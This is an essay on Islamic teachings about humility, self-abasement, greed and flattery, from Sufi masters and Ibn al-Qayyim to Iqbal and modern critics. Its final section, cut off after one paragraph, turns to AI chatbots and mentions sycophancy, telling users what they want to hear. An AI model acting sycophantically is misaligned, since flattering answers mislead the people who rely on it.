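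Ibn al-Jawzī tells of a disciple, Aḥmad ibn Abī al-Ḥawārī, who had agreed to do whatever his master Abū Sulaymān ordered. When Aḥmad reported that he had lit the furnace and asked what to do next, Abū Sulaymān told him to sit in it, and he did. Ibn al-Jawzī doubted the story, but answered it with a hadith about a commander who lost his temper with his soldiers. The commander reminded them that the Prophet had told them to obey him, had them light a fire and ordered them into it. They were about to go in when a young man persuaded them to ask the Prophet first. The Prophet said that if they had entered the fire they would never have left it.

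These soldiers owed obedience to a commander whom the Prophet himself had appointed, an authority most shaykhs lack, but their duty to obey did not extend to sin. Defenders of Sufi discipline can accept this limit, and many have said that a master who orders something unlawful has no claim to obedience. The disciple then keeps some of the judgement that al-Ghazālī told him to surrender, because he has to recognise an unlawful order. Under this rule he could refuse to rob a bathhouse, but he could not refuse a lawful humiliation that was doing him no good.

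Masters are also at risk of pride, since a shaykh lives among people who have promised never to contradict him. Khalil reports a Sufi saying that the desire for leadership is the last obstacle on the path to God. Ibn al-Jawzī records a teacher telling his pupil that seeing Abū Yazīd once would do him more good than seeing God seventy times. He also quotes Abū Yazīd as saying that his banner was greater than Muḥammad's. Sufis have usually explained such boasts as the words of a man who had lost all sense of a separate self, but a disciple humiliating himself in the market would have had to take that explanation on trust.

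## Greed as the source of abasement, 13th to 16th centuries

The Shādhilīs, who sent some of their recruits out to beg, also produced the best-known Muslim account of why people abase themselves. Ibn ʿAṭāʾ Allāh (d. 1309), a scholar from Alexandria and an early master of the order, thought people did it because they wanted something someone else had. He makes this point in three consecutive aphorisms of his *Al-Ḥikam*, a short book that disciples learned by heart. He writes that the branches of abasement (dhull) grow only from a seed of greed, that nothing leads a person on like illusion, and that a man is free of whatever he has given up hope of getting and a slave to whatever he covets.

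Al-Ghazālī's account of humility as a mean focused on how far a person lowers himself. Ibn ʿAṭāʾ Allāh, and after him Ibn al-Qayyim and Birgivi, paid more attention to why he does it. On their view, a person might wash a beggar's feet out of humility but abase himself just by smiling at a rich man's joke.

### How greed turns into slavery

The Arabic word for greed in these aphorisms is ṭamaʿ. In his commentary, published in English as *Sharh al-Hikam al-Ata'iyya* (2004), Ibn ʿAbbād of Ronda explains it as wanting what other people have. The term therefore covers a poor man who waits around hoping for a dinner invitation, but not a miser who hoards his own gold.

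The Sufi Abū Bakr al-Warrāq connected greed with abasement before Ibn ʿAṭāʾ Allāh did. Ibn ʿAbbād quotes him as saying that greed is the child of doubt about what God has decreed, that its trade is abasement and that it ends in deprivation. An Arabic saying in *Greed*, a collection on a Shia website, says that ḥirṣ, another word for greed, is dhull and mahāna (blameworthy abasement) for anyone who takes it up.

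Ibn ʿAjība, the Moroccan scholar who begged in his own town at his master's command, joined the three aphorisms into a sequence. In *Wakening Aspiration*, his commentary on the same book, he writes that illusion produces greed, which leads to abasement and slavery. The illusion is the belief that other people can benefit or harm, give or withhold.

Suppose a judgeship falls vacant, and a scholar thinks of it as the governor's to give and begins to want it. The governor can now please or disappoint him, so he puts off a criticism he had meant to make, and then finds something to admire in an unjust ruling. The governor may not have asked for any of this, or even know that the scholar wants the post. Eventually the scholar follows the governor's wishes habitually. Ibn ʿAjība calls this slavery because love for a thing makes a person blind and deaf, and so puts him under its control.

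The governor thus has a hold on the scholar only because he controls the judgeship and the scholar wants it. The scholar can't change who controls the post, but if he stops wanting it, he has no more reason to flatter the governor than to flatter a stranger. This is what Ibn ʿAṭāʾ Allāh means by being free of a thing one has despaired of. The despair concerns other people, not God, and Ibn ʿAbbād describes it as the heart no longer being occupied with the thing.

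The amount at stake can be small. Ibn ʿAṭāʾ Allāh's teacher, Abū al-ʿAbbās al-Mursī, once bought something for half a dirham from a man in Alexandria who knew him. It crossed his mind that the man might not take the money. He heard a voice telling him that a person keeps his religion safe by giving up greed for what creatures have. Al-Mursī had not flattered the man or asked for a discount, but someone who hopes for a discount will probably be a little friendlier to the seller than he would otherwise be.

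### Does the argument need God?

Ibn ʿAṭāʾ Allāh would also deny that the governor controls the judgeship. He holds that God alone gives and withholds, and asks how someone who cannot relieve his own need could relieve another person's. His model is Abraham. When King Nimrod had him hurled from a catapult towards a fire, the angel Gabriel appeared and asked whether he needed anything. Abraham answered, "As for you, no. As for Allah, yes."

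Al-Mursī's teacher, Abū al-Ḥasan al-Shādhilī, after whom the order is named, applied the same idea to ordinary life. A man began to follow him because he had heard that al-Shādhilī knew alchemy. Al-Shādhilī told the man that he had divided people into enemies and friends, and that unless God willed it, his enemies could not prick him with a thorn and his friends could not help him. He had therefore stopped expecting anything from either group, and this was the alchemy he could teach.

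A reader who doubts the theology can still accept most of the argument, because wanting what another person controls gives that person power over one's conduct, whether or not God ultimately decides what happens. The theology matters when someone cannot stop wanting. A father with hungry children will not give up hoping for food, nor should he. Ibn ʿAṭāʾ Allāh can tell him to direct that hope to God and to regard the merchant who feeds him as God's means of doing so. Without the theology, the father's best protection is to have several merchants to ask, so that no single one can dictate terms.

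Even a believer could object that if God gives the judgeship, He presumably gives it through the governor, so a scholar might conclude that God wants him to charm the governor. Ibn ʿAṭāʾ Allāh anticipates something like this objection. He tells his reader to accept things from people only if he sees God as the giver behind them, and then only what agrees with "knowledge", which here means religious law. The law would rule out praising injustice, which al-Ghazālī had classed as a sin no matter who offered the reward.

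### Staying at work

Near the beginning of his book, Ibn ʿAṭāʾ Allāh warns that if God has placed someone in a trade and he wants to leave it for a life of devotion, he is indulging a hidden desire. For him, wanting nothing from people is therefore no reason to give up a job.

Ibn ʿAbbād supports the warning with a long extract from another of Ibn ʿAṭāʾ Allāh's works, *al-Tanwīr*. In it, the devil tells a working man that his heart would become pure if he gave up earning a living. The man stops working in order to depend on God alone, but he is not strong enough for such a life. He starts to worry about his next meal and ends up depending on other people and asking them for money.

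Ibn ʿAṭāʾ Allāh had nearly made the same mistake. He went to al-Mursī intending to give up his legal studies and withdraw from other people. Before he could mention this, al-Mursī told him about another scholar who had wanted to do the same, and said he had instructed that scholar to stay where he was. According to Ibn ʿAbbād, a man can tell that God wants him to keep working if his income is steady, his work does his religion no harm, and he does not crave what other people have. A man can therefore earn a salary and still be free from greed, and most people probably need a salary to be free from it.

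Someone who needs nobody may also become proud of it. Ibn ʿAjība quotes with approval a poet whose contentment has made him "proud above people as a king is proud", and he promises that all creatures will become slaves to the man who stops hoping for anything from them. This sounds more like becoming a master than being freed from slavery. But Ibn ʿAjība also reproduces al-Shādhilī's warning that learning and good works ruin a person if they do not leave him humble towards God's creatures. Ibn ʿAbbād distinguishes people who expect nothing from others because they trust God from those who expect nothing because they think badly of everyone.

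### The abasement that draws gifts

Ibn ʿAṭāʾ Allāh blames abasement before people but recommends it before God. He writes that nothing brings God's gifts to a person faster than abasement and need. His word for abasement here is dhilla, the form that the Qurʾan never uses in a good sense. Elsewhere he tells readers to realise their own attributes so that God will support them with His. If they realise their abasement (dhull), God will help them with His might (ʿizz), and if they realise their weakness, He will help them with His power.

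For the same reason, Ibn ʿAṭāʾ Allāh prefers a sin that leaves a person feeling low and needy to an act of worship that leaves him pleased with himself. He is comparing their results, not permitting sin. In his view every creature is always in need, so believers do not have to produce this need in themselves, and hardship only reminds people of it.

Ibn ʿAṭāʾ Allāh holds that gifts follow abasement before God, but that nobody should practise it to get them. A believer who did so would be behaving like the scholar who lowers himself before the governor to get a post, which is the fault he condemns. He tells his readers to pray to show that they are servants, and asks how a prayer made today could cause a gift that God decreed before time began. Khalil likewise writes that God exalts those who lower themselves, provided that exaltation is not their goal.

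The believer is also really helpless, whereas the flatterer has to pretend. But most people probably pray from mixed motives, and a worshipper who notices some calculation in his prayers would do better to keep praying than to wait for a pure motive.

### Ibn al-Qayyim's look-alikes

Ibn al-Qayyim (d. 1350), a jurist of Damascus, discussed the same contrast in *The Book of the Spirit*. Much of the book concerns the souls of the dead, but one chapter distinguishes good qualities from bad ones that resemble them. He thought it might be the most useful chapter in the book. *المنتقى من كتاب الروح* ("Selections from the Book of the Spirit") includes three pairs that bear on humility.

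| Praised | Blamed | How Ibn al-Qayyim separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Humility (tawāḍuʿ) | Mahāna | The first comes from knowing God and oneself, the second from pursuing an appetite |
| Pardon (ʿafw) | Dhull | The first gives up revenge out of generosity when able to take it, the second out of incapacity and fear |
| Courtesy (mudārāt) | Flattery (mudāhana) | The first is gentle in order to bring someone to the truth, the second in order to leave him in error |

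For Ibn al-Qayyim, humility arises when a person knows God's names, attributes and majesty, and also knows the defects of his own soul and actions. His heart then breaks before God, and he lowers "the wing of dhull and mercy" to God's servants. The Qurʾan uses that image for kindness to parents, and Ibn al-Qayyim extends it to everyone. Mahāna is baseness, which means giving oneself up and degrading oneself to satisfy one's appetites. His example is the tawāḍuʿ of low people who are after something they desire. He calls even this false humility tawāḍuʿ, which suggests that he expected the two to look the same.

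English versions of the passage differ in tone. *The Difference between Humility and Humiliation* (2021) turns the description into instructions, saying that a person "should consider the people superior to him". In the Arabic, Ibn al-Qayyim describes what a humble person sees and calls this character a gift that God gives to those He loves. A reader who followed the English as a rule might end up with the lowered shoulders that earlier Sufis mocked.

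For Ibn al-Qayyim, a humble person sees himself as superior to no one and as having no claim on anyone. Al-Ghazālī's humble person lowers himself less, giving up only a little of a rank he knows he has. Al-Ghazālī blamed the scholar who straightened a cobbler's sandals. Ibn al-Qayyim presumably would not call this mahāna, because his definition depends on hoping for gain and the scholar hoped to get nothing from the cobbler.

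Ibn al-Qayyim's view that a humble person sees no right of his own against anyone helps explain why one might admire the Prophet for seating a paralysed beggar on his own thigh, an act that was hard to fit into al-Ghazālī's scheme. But the view is harder to accept if people have rights they ought to insist on, because someone who sees no right of his own will have trouble explaining why his employer should pay him. Perhaps Ibn al-Qayyim meant claims to deference and gratitude, since as a jurist he certainly knew that a worker can sue for his wages.

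### Worship as love and abasement

Ibn al-Qayyim's definition of worship explains why he could require dhull towards God while blaming it elsewhere. In *Madārij al-sālikīn* ("Stages of the Travellers"), a long commentary on an earlier Sufi manual, he defines worship as the greatest love joined to the greatest abasement. He notes that Arabs call a well-trodden road muʿabbad, from the same root as the words for worship and servant. The root of dhull was similarly used for smooth paths and docile animals.

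By this definition, worship requires both complete love and complete submission. A prisoner who obeys a jailer he hates is not worshipping him, and neither is a mother who adores her baby but does not submit to it. A Muslim may give complete love and submission together only to God, but may show lesser degrees to other people, since Ibn al-Qayyim told believers to lower the wing of dhull to one another.

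The definition also shows why these writers took greed so seriously. Ibn ʿAbbād argues that to covet a thing is to love it, and that this amounts to worshipping it. The scholar who longs for the judgeship above everything, and who will say whatever the governor likes to get it, has both ingredients of worship, love and abasement. Ibn ʿAṭāʾ Allāh had written that a person becomes the slave of whatever he loves, and that God does not like him to be a slave to anyone but Him.

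Ibn ʿAbbād's version is too sweeping, because people want all sorts of things without worshipping them. Ibn al-Qayyim draws finer distinctions in *The Book of the Spirit*, where he considers the love of family, gold, horses and land. A man who loves these because they help him to serve God earns a reward. One who likes them as people naturally do does not sin unless he prefers them to what God wants, although his love for God is less complete. One who makes them his goal and puts them first wrongs himself. By this standard, the scholar may want to be a judge, but he is at fault if he praises an unjust ruling to become one.

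According to Ibn al-Qayyim, people can check whether they love and hate for God's sake by seeing whether their dislike of a bad man turns into love because he has done them favours. A scholar, for example, could ask himself whether he thought better of a governor's rulings after the governor's last gift.

### Birgivi's list

The Ottoman moralist Birgivi (d. 1573) limited how far people should lower themselves and also considered their motives. In Tosun Bayrak's free English version, Birgivi commends appearing a little less than one is but calls it a sin to appear abject. He also names several kinds of "unlawful humility" that have little to do with how lowly a person appears. One is giving someone a small present in the hope of a bigger one. Another is going to a feast uninvited, and he quotes a hadith that such a guest enters as a thief and leaves as a plunderer.

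Birgivi forbids people to cultivate officials, judges, generals or the influential rich for some benefit, so a merchant may not visit a judge in the hope of future favours. He makes an exception if the powerful person holds something that rightfully belongs to the visitor and the visitor really needs it. A widow may therefore visit a judge who is withholding an inheritance she needs. The exception is sensible because the powerful could otherwise keep other people's property by making it humiliating to collect.

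Birgivi does not think that low-status work abases anyone. He praises people who work as shepherds, porters or masons to support their families, even when they could do something grander. A porter also bends down for money, but the difference seems to be that he gives honest work for what he receives, while a courtier gives only deference. Birgivi does not state this principle, but it fits most of his examples.

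His limit applies to behaviour. In private, he recommends thinking oneself lower than everybody, and even asks the reader whether he can sincerely admit to being worse than the Devil. He anticipates the objection that such a person could never correct a sinner, and compares him to a nurse raising a great lord's children. She scolds and punishes them when she must, but never supposes that their father values her more than he values them. By this reasoning, a man who thinks very little of himself could still tell a governor that his ruling is wrong.

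Birgivi ends with four reasons for lowering oneself that he calls hypocritical and fraudulent: fear of the powerful, hope of gain from the rich, a wish for pity and a wish for acceptance. The last two are useful additions because they cover people who want neither money nor office. Self-abasement can also be wrong without being fraudulent, as with the courtiers al-Ghazālī had described, who were no longer pretending because they had come to believe their own flattery.

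### Depending on an employer

According to the translation in *Three Distinctions Often Confused*, Ibn al-Qayyim counts the humility of "anyone who seeks something from someone else" as mahāna. Taken literally, this condemns nearly every employee. For example, an accountant who needs her salary may greet her employer warmly, answer his messages quickly and avoid interrupting him. She would probably be less attentive if he could not dismiss her.

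His other distinctions give a better answer. Suppose the accountant's employer wants to leave a large loss out of the accounts. If she waits until he is in a good mood and politely tells him that he has to report it, that is mudārāt, courtesy that serves the truth. If she politely tells him that nobody will notice, it is mudāhana. She would like to keep her job in both cases, so the difference is whether she lets that wish decide what she tells him about the loss.

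One can separate mixed motives by imagining that the need disappears. If the accountant inherited a fortune and kept her job, she might still greet her employer warmly but stop laughing at his jokes. That would suggest that she had greeted him out of good manners but laughed for the sake of her salary. The test resembles the one al-Ghazālī gave for presents. It is imperfect because people are bad at predicting what they would do if they were rich, but it at least draws attention to the behaviour worth examining.

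### Bowing out of fear

A man who bows to a tyrant for fear of being killed may covet nothing the tyrant has, so Ibn ʿAṭāʾ Allāh's aphorism that abasement grows from greed doesn't obviously apply to him. Ibn ʿAjība extends the aphorism by arguing that fear comes from the same illusion as greed, the belief that people can harm or help by their own power. Al-Shādhilī had likewise given up both his enemies and his friends. One could also call the man greedy for his life, but greed would then mean any desire, and the aphorism would mean only that people lower themselves for a reason.

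Ibn al-Qayyim treats fear separately. He says that someone who gives up revenge out of incapacity, fear and abjectness of soul deserves blame, and that a man who takes rightful revenge may be better than him. Birgivi also lists fear among the bad motives. Al-Ghazālī, by contrast, had excused a visitor who kissed a tyrant's hand out of fear.

The disagreement shrinks once one sees that Ibn al-Qayyim was distinguishing forgiveness from restraint out of fear. A villager who says nothing when soldiers steal his goat has not pardoned them, and he should not mistake his silence for mildness. It doesn't follow that he ought to attack the soldiers. His silence is reasonable, and he can admit that it comes from fear.

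Fear also comes in degrees. A man who bows to save his life and a man who bows to avoid a frown both act from fear, but most people would excuse only the first, because they compare what each man gave up with what he stood to lose. So even an account that begins with motives must eventually consider degree.

### Abasement from habit

The most difficult case is someone who lowers himself for no reason. A clerk, for example, might have worked for thirty years under a violent master who then died and left him a comfortable pension. The clerk still looks at the floor when a well-dressed man speaks to him, gives up his place in every queue and apologises when others bump into him. He hopes for nothing from these people and is not afraid of them.

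Some such people do want something. The wish for acceptance that Birgivi describes would explain many of them, and a person may not notice how badly he wants strangers to approve of him. In other cases, fear or greed started the habit and has since gone. Ibn ʿAṭāʾ Allāh's image of the seed and the tree allows for this, since a tree keeps growing long after its seed has disappeared. But his remedy is to give up the hope behind the habit, which does not help the clerk because he no longer has that hope.

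Ibn al-Qayyim's definition of mahāna does not cover the clerk either, because the clerk is not pursuing an appetite. His definition of humility is more useful. It says that real humility comes from knowledge of God and of one's own faults, and the clerk's behaviour comes from neither, so it is not humility. Many unassertive people probably fit neither definition.

Ibn ʿAṭāʾ Allāh's remarks on humility raise the same difficulty. He says that when a humble man lowers himself, he thinks himself beneath even that act. If he takes the worst seat in a room, he feels it is more than he deserves. The clerk feels the same way. In the next aphorism, however, Ibn ʿAṭāʾ Allāh adds that real humility comes from seeing God's greatness, which excludes a man who lowers himself because a bully taught him to. This also suggests a cure for the clerk, as long as he does not imagine God as another such master.

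## Modern disputes over humility and self-respect

Muhammad Iqbal (d. 1938), a poet and philosopher from Lahore, thought that whole peoples could learn to abase themselves. His Persian poem *Asrār-i khudī* appeared in 1915, when European empires governed most of the world's Muslims. Reynold Nicholson's English translation, *The Secrets of the Self* (1920), opens with a statement of philosophy that Iqbal wrote for him. In it, Iqbal says that the moral ideal is self-affirmation rather than self-negation, and that whatever strengthens a personality is good and whatever weakens it is bad.

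This sounded like praise of the pride that earlier moralists had attacked, and the title strengthened that impression. Vahid (1964), in *Iqbal and His Critics*, explains that khudī, Iqbal's word for the self, ordinarily meant pride or conceit in Persian and Urdu. Iqbal expected the confusion and warned in his preface that khudī here means only awareness of the self, according to a summary translated by Umar (1993) in *Contours of Ambivalence*. Iqbal's programme is also fairly traditional. The self must first obey God's law, then learn self-control, and only then act as God's deputy on earth. It becomes more individual as it comes closer to God, whom Iqbal calls the most unique individual.

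In the preface, Iqbal blames the decline of Muslims on the belief that the self is an illusion. He attributes this belief to Ibn al-ʿArabī's teaching on the unity of being (waḥdat al-wujūd), which holds that only God truly exists. In his view, philosophers might have argued about the idea harmlessly, but Persian poets made it beautiful and so spread passivity among ordinary people. He singles out Ḥāfiẓ, the most loved of the Persian lyric poets.

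Iqbal makes the same charge in the poem through a fable. Tigers are killing a flock of sheep, and an old sheep, who knows that sheep cannot learn to fight, decides to turn the tigers into sheep. He poses as a prophet and preaches that strength leads to ruin and that Paradise is only for the weak. The tigers are tired of struggle and like what they hear. They start eating grass, which blunts their teeth and drains their courage, and they call their decline "Moral Culture". According to the chapter's title, subject races invented self-negation to weaken their rulers. Nietzsche had said something similar about Christian humility, and Iqbal thought Nietzsche had glimpsed the right ideal but spoiled it with atheism and aristocratic prejudice.

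Iqbal's charge is weak as history. He writes that Ibn al-ʿArabī's influence over the Persian poets was complete by the fourteenth century, but the Ottoman, Safavid and Mughal empires all reached their height after that. ʿAbd al-Qādir, who led the Algerian resistance to France in the 1830s and 1840s, was a devoted student of Ibn al-ʿArabī. A doctrine may still do harm in a society that is already losing confidence, but Iqbal would need evidence of that beyond the poetry.

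### How asking weakens the self

Al-Ghazālī's reasons for forbidding begging concerned God and the giver as well as the beggar. Iqbal, who gives the subject a chapter of his poem, objects mainly that asking "disintegrates the Self". He tells the reader to stop petitioning for office and to avoid favours. He says a man dying of thirst should not ask for a cup of water, even from Khiḍr, the legendary figure who drank from the Fountain of Life. He also gives the example of the moon, which lives on the sun's light and carries the mark of that debt on her heart.

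In his statement for Nicholson, Iqbal counts anything a person gains without effort as "asking". A rich man's son who inherits a fortune is therefore a beggar, and so is anyone who thinks other people's thoughts. This reverses the usual ranking by placing a porter, who earns his wage and owes nobody anything, above the heir whose bags he carries. Birgivi had praised porters for much the same reason.

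But the definition is too wide, because it would condemn a sick man who lets his daughter cook for him, though this need not weaken or degrade him. Al-Ghazālī's rule is better because it allows people to ask relatives and friends who will not think less of them for it. The remark about other people's thoughts is also too strong, since Iqbal drew openly on Rūmī and the French philosopher Henri Bergson. He contrasts asking with love, which he defines as the desire to absorb and assimilate, so he presumably objected to repeating ideas without making them one's own.

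### The Sufis answer

Many Sufis took the lines on Ḥāfiẓ as an attack on Sufism. *The controversy over Allama Iqbal's Asraar-i-Khudi*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*, describes how Hasan Nizami, a Sufi journalist in Delhi, wrote against the poem and asked others to do the same. Muzaffar Ahmad Fazli, a retired canal official, complained in a verse reply that Iqbal and his like had called the saints sheep. Vahid, who firmly supports Iqbal, dismisses both men as poor scholars but admits that they reached a much larger public than Iqbal's replies did.

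Iqbal removed the lines and the preface from the second edition in 1918. He explained that he had been criticising a literary ideal and not Ḥāfiẓ himself, and Nicholson records that Iqbal took nothing back. In 1952 Nizami conceded that Iqbal had been right to oppose renouncing the world, since the Qurʾan teaches people to pray for good in this life as well as the next.

Iqbal did not oppose Sufism as such, and Oesterheld (2013) notes that he was himself an initiate of the Qādirī order. One of the stories in his poem concerns a disciple of the Indian saint Bū ʿAlī Qalandar who, walking lost in thought, fails to make way for a governor. The governor's staff-bearer breaks his staff over the disciple's head. Bū ʿAlī has no office and wants none, but he fears the governor less than most courtiers do. He writes to the sultan, telling him to arrest the governor or lose his kingdom, and the terrified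 sultan begs for pardon.

Later defenders of Sufism replied on points of doctrine. In the second part of his article, Umar denies that Sufis consider the self literally an illusion. He says they hold that only God is absolutely real, but that everything else receives from Him a reality of its own at its own level. Umar thinks Iqbal confused this with pantheism, the view that God and the universe are one substance. Iqbal admitted in 1925 that after so many years of Western philosophy he tended to look at Islam from that point of view.

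Farook, in *Iqbal's Critique of Tasawwuf*, replies similarly on annihilation (fanāʾ), the Sufi term for losing oneself in God. Al-Junayd taught that the servant's attributes give way to God's, and al-Hujwīrī that attributes can perish but essences cannot. On this account, a Sufi gives up his own will and gains a better one, which is close to what Iqbal wanted. Farook also points out that the early Sufis preached detachment to a community growing rich on conquest, whereas Iqbal was addressing people who had already been humiliated. Preaching detachment could therefore help the first audience but harm the second.

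The defenders do not agree among themselves, however. Khalil writes that many Sufis consider everything other than God illusory, and that at the highest stage a person sees his ego to be as unreal as a mirage. Iqbal therefore did not invent the doctrine he attacked. Farook also quotes a twelfth-century Persian Sufi, ʿAyn al-Quḍāt, who defined discipleship as adoring the master and said that a disciple who follows his own desire worships himself. Such training might well make it hard for a disciple to stand up to a governor.

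Even if the self is unreal, that is no reason to grovel before anyone, because a governor's self is no more real than a scholar's. The danger is that people apply the doctrine selectively, since it is much easier to tell a poor man that he is nothing than to tell a governor.

### What a believer may not give away

Shiʿi Muslims, who believe that the Prophet's authority passed to his cousin ʿAlī and a line of imams after him, have an unusually strong text against self-abasement. The sixth imam, Jaʿfar al-Ṣādiq (d. 765), taught that God has left all of a believer's affairs to him but has not left him free to abase himself. Al-Ṣādiq bases this rule on the verse that ascribes might to God, His Messenger and the believers (Q 63:8), and concludes that a believer should be mighty and not abject. Thaqalayn, an online hadith library, gives the Arabic and the chain of narrators from al-Kāfī, the hadith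 collection by al-Kulaynī (d. 941). IslamPlus' *Prohibition of Disgracing Oneself* has a shorter wording from the same collection.

Al-Ghazālī defines the humble man as one who gives up part of the rank he could claim, but his definition leaves unclear why the man could not give up all of it. Al-Ṣādiq would answer that a believer may waive his place at a gathering because it belongs to him, but not his dignity, which comes from God and does not belong to him. Ibn al-Jawzī reasoned similarly when he said that nobody may slap a clown, even if the clown agrees.

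The report does not explain which acts count as abasement. Al-Kulaynī put it in the last chapter of his book on jihād, under a heading that warns against taking on more than one can bear. Al-Tirmidhī had already used the same heading for the Prophet's saying that a believer should not humiliate himself, so both compilers connected dignity with prudence.

The words that Shiʿis ascribe to Ḥusayn, the Prophet's grandson, are harder to call prudent. In 680, an Umayyad army surrounded him and a small group of companions at Karbala. In the best-known version, he says that his enemies have left him a choice between the sword and abasement (dhilla), and that abasement is far from him and his people. He died in the fighting. The words survive in several versions, and they are better evidence of what Shiʿis admire than of exactly what he said.

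A trial can kill a person without breaking him, so Ḥusayn's trial was not necessarily too heavy for him, even though he had no hope of winning. A man who denounces a tyrant and then betrays his friends in prison has misjudged what he can bear. Ḥusayn, as his followers remember him, judged correctly that he could bear death but not submission.

Modern Shiʿi writers also warn against confusing humility with abjectness. *Humility in the Conduct of Great Scholars*, an article in a Shiʿi quarterly, defines a humble person as someone who does not consider himself superior, thinks others better than himself and is content with his position. It takes its criteria from the Qurʾan and hadith and its examples from eminent recent scholars. Contentment with one's position is an attractive quality in a famous scholar, but the same contentment in his cook could also let him avoid raising her wages.

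### Does humility hide a person's strengths?

Khalil traces a different complaint among Western philosophers, from Montaigne and Spinoza to Hume and Nietzsche, who saw little good in a quality that prizes lowliness and keeps people from knowing their own worth. He quotes the philosopher Hare, who wrote in 1996 that it is hard to see who benefits when people dismiss their own strengths, especially if they also let others treat them with contempt. Some recent philosophers have answered by redefining a humble person as someone who avoids overestimating herself, admits her mistakes and does not try to look more accomplished than she is.

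Khalil thinks the complaint is weaker against Islam because Muslims take as their model a man who overcame his enemies and came to rule, whereas Christians meditate on a God who became man and suffered humiliation and defeat. Muslim writers were therefore more reluctant than medieval Christians to let humility become self-abasement before other people.

The contrast is too simple. Shiʿis honour Ḥusayn, who was defeated and killed, and have taken his death as a lesson in refusing abasement, so a religion can honour a victim without honouring humiliation. Muslim writers also said many things that Hare could have quoted against them. Al-Ghazālī approved the saying that a believer rises with God as he falls in his own eyes, and Birgivi asked his readers whether they could admit to being worse than the Devil. Khalil himself lists seeing others as superior among the marks of humility. He is right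 about the ideal of the Prophet "without abasement", but Muslims also held competing ideals.

He also offers two direct replies to the charge that humility blinds people to their own worth. One is that every soul has value because God made it, and made it for eternal happiness. God breathed His spirit into Adam, and a well-known hadith says that God created Adam "in his image". The Arabic pronoun could refer to God or to Adam. If it refers to Adam, the hadith means only that God made him fully grown. Khalil notes that Ibn al-ʿArabī accepted both readings.

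This reply works well against contempt. If a governor sneers at a street sweeper, the sweeper has a reason to think the governor is wrong, regardless of what the sweeper has achieved. The reply is less useful against the charge about strengths, because knowing that everyone has worth doesn't help a person recognize what she is good at. A surgeon who believes that God values her soul may still wrongly think she is a bad surgeon. Being created by God would not be enough to establish this worth, since God also made insects and stones, so the reply depends on the spirit and the image.

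Khalil's other reply deals with strengths directly. The Qurʾan repeatedly tells people to remember what God has given them, and nobody can be thankful for a gift she refuses to notice, so a person who ignores her talents for fear of pride commits another fault, ingratitude. Remembering that the talent is a gift, which God could take back, protects her from pride. The surgeon can therefore know exactly how skilled she is and still be humble. This argument seems to me better than the other in one respect, because even someone who credits luck and good teachers instead of God could use it.

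Khalil weakens the reply by adding that Sufi teachers encouraged people to notice their worldly blessings but discouraged them from noticing their virtues, in case they stopped trying to improve. On this view, a woman may know that she is a good surgeon but not that she is brave. Yet she has to know roughly how brave she is to answer the Sufi masters' call for brave people to stand up to tyrants. Al-Muḥāsibī's practice of testing oneself offers a solution, since she can remember, without congratulating herself, how she behaved the last time someone threatened her.

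The same teachers wanted people to be satisfied with their lot in this world and dissatisfied only with their spiritual state. This is good advice for a merchant tempted by greed, but much more doubtful for someone whose lot is another person's doing.

### People with no rank to lower

Most people who practise humility in the classical texts have high status. The Prophet sweeps his floor while ruling Arabia, a caliph fetches his own lamp oil, and a scholar greets a cobbler. Al-Ghazālī repeats an old saying that humility is beautiful in everyone but more beautiful in the rich, and that pride is ugly in everyone but uglier in the poor. Khalil, alluding to Nietzsche, explains the first half of the saying by observing that humility comes all too naturally to the powerless, while the powerful have to choose it.

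The second half of the saying is the troubling one, because enslaved people, servants and wives lived with men who demanded their deference and could punish them for withholding it. Advice to think everyone better than oneself, bear insults calmly and accept one's lot would have served those men's interests. In her 2019 book Gendered Morality, Zahra Ayubi argues that al-Ghazālī, al-Ṭūsī and the later Persian moralist Davānī had an elite man in mind when they described the ethical human being. Women and lower-status men appear mostly as people he must manage well.

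Al-ʿAskarī's test of power sharpens the difficulty, because a slave's bow to his master usually does show that he cannot resist. The slave could be humble before God, or towards a younger slave, but an onlooker could hardly tell whether he was humble towards his master. Khalil offers Pharaoh's wife Āsiya as an example of patience for people in this position, and she is a better example than his discussion shows. In the Qurʾan she asks God to save her from Pharaoh and his deeds (Q 66:11), so she endures her husband's power without accepting that he is right.

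One reply to the objection is that the moralists directed their harshest criticism at masters. The Prophet rebuked Abū Dharr for insulting Bilāl and did not tell Bilāl to be humbler. In another report from al-Ṣādiq, which IslamPlus reproduces, God will publicly disgrace anyone who degrades a believer for being poor. The tradition therefore sides with those who are degraded, but these warnings give a servant no relief before the Day of Judgement if his employer ignores them.

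Amina wadud, an American scholar of the Qurʾan, argues in her 2006 book Inside the Gender Jihad that God's oneness means only God is above anyone, so no human being can stand above another. In her view, a man who claims to rank over a woman repeats the sin of Iblīs, who said of Adam, "I am better than him." By her argument, a husband who demands submission lacks humility, and his wife's refusal is not pride.

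Defenders of the older family law answer that a husband's authority over his wife does not make him her superior. They say that a wife who obeys her husband within the limits God has set is obeying God, and may well stand higher with Him than her husband does. The distinction is sound in itself, since a soldier can obey an officer without thinking him a better man. But under classical law a husband could divorce at will, while his wife generally needed his consent or a judge's ruling. The harder it is for her to leave, the less her deference shows about whether she would defer by choice.

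Ayubi finds material for a better answer in the same books she criticises, because their authors' beliefs about God and moral responsibility apply to every soul. Al-Ghazālī argues against begging on the grounds that other people are only God's servants too, and this applies to masters and husbands as well as the rich. Al-Ṣādiq's rule that a believer has no right to abase himself is stronger still, because it means nobody can acquire that right by hiring him. An employer who pays him to cook is therefore not entitled to make him grovel.

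If a rich woman calls her cook stupid every day, and the cook says nothing because she needs the job, the cook's silence is neither humility nor a fault. She need not believe the insult, and she may ask for her unpaid wages without being proud, since they are hers. Al-Dārānī would require her to accept that her employer may prove the better of the two on the Day of Judgement, but he would also require the employer to accept the same about her.

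The cook will not easily learn from these books how to recover her confidence. Nearly all the exercises, from carrying firewood to cleaning latrines, are meant to humble people, and she already does such work. Miskawayh prescribed training for the timid, but he had in mind a free man who could safely pick quarrels. Iqbal comes closest to helping her when he praises people who live by their own work and keep their self-respect. But in his fable he sympathizes with the tigers, and treats the sheep they rule and kill only as a danger to the tigers' character.

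## Does the distinction sort the deference of AI systems?

A cook who stays silent when her employer calls her stupid may be protecting her wages. A chatbot also stays polite when a user insults it, but it has no wages to protect, and nobody knows whether an insult matters to it. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and then, in part, from people's ratings of their answers. The companies that make chatbots want them to be obliging but to avoid what the companies call sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

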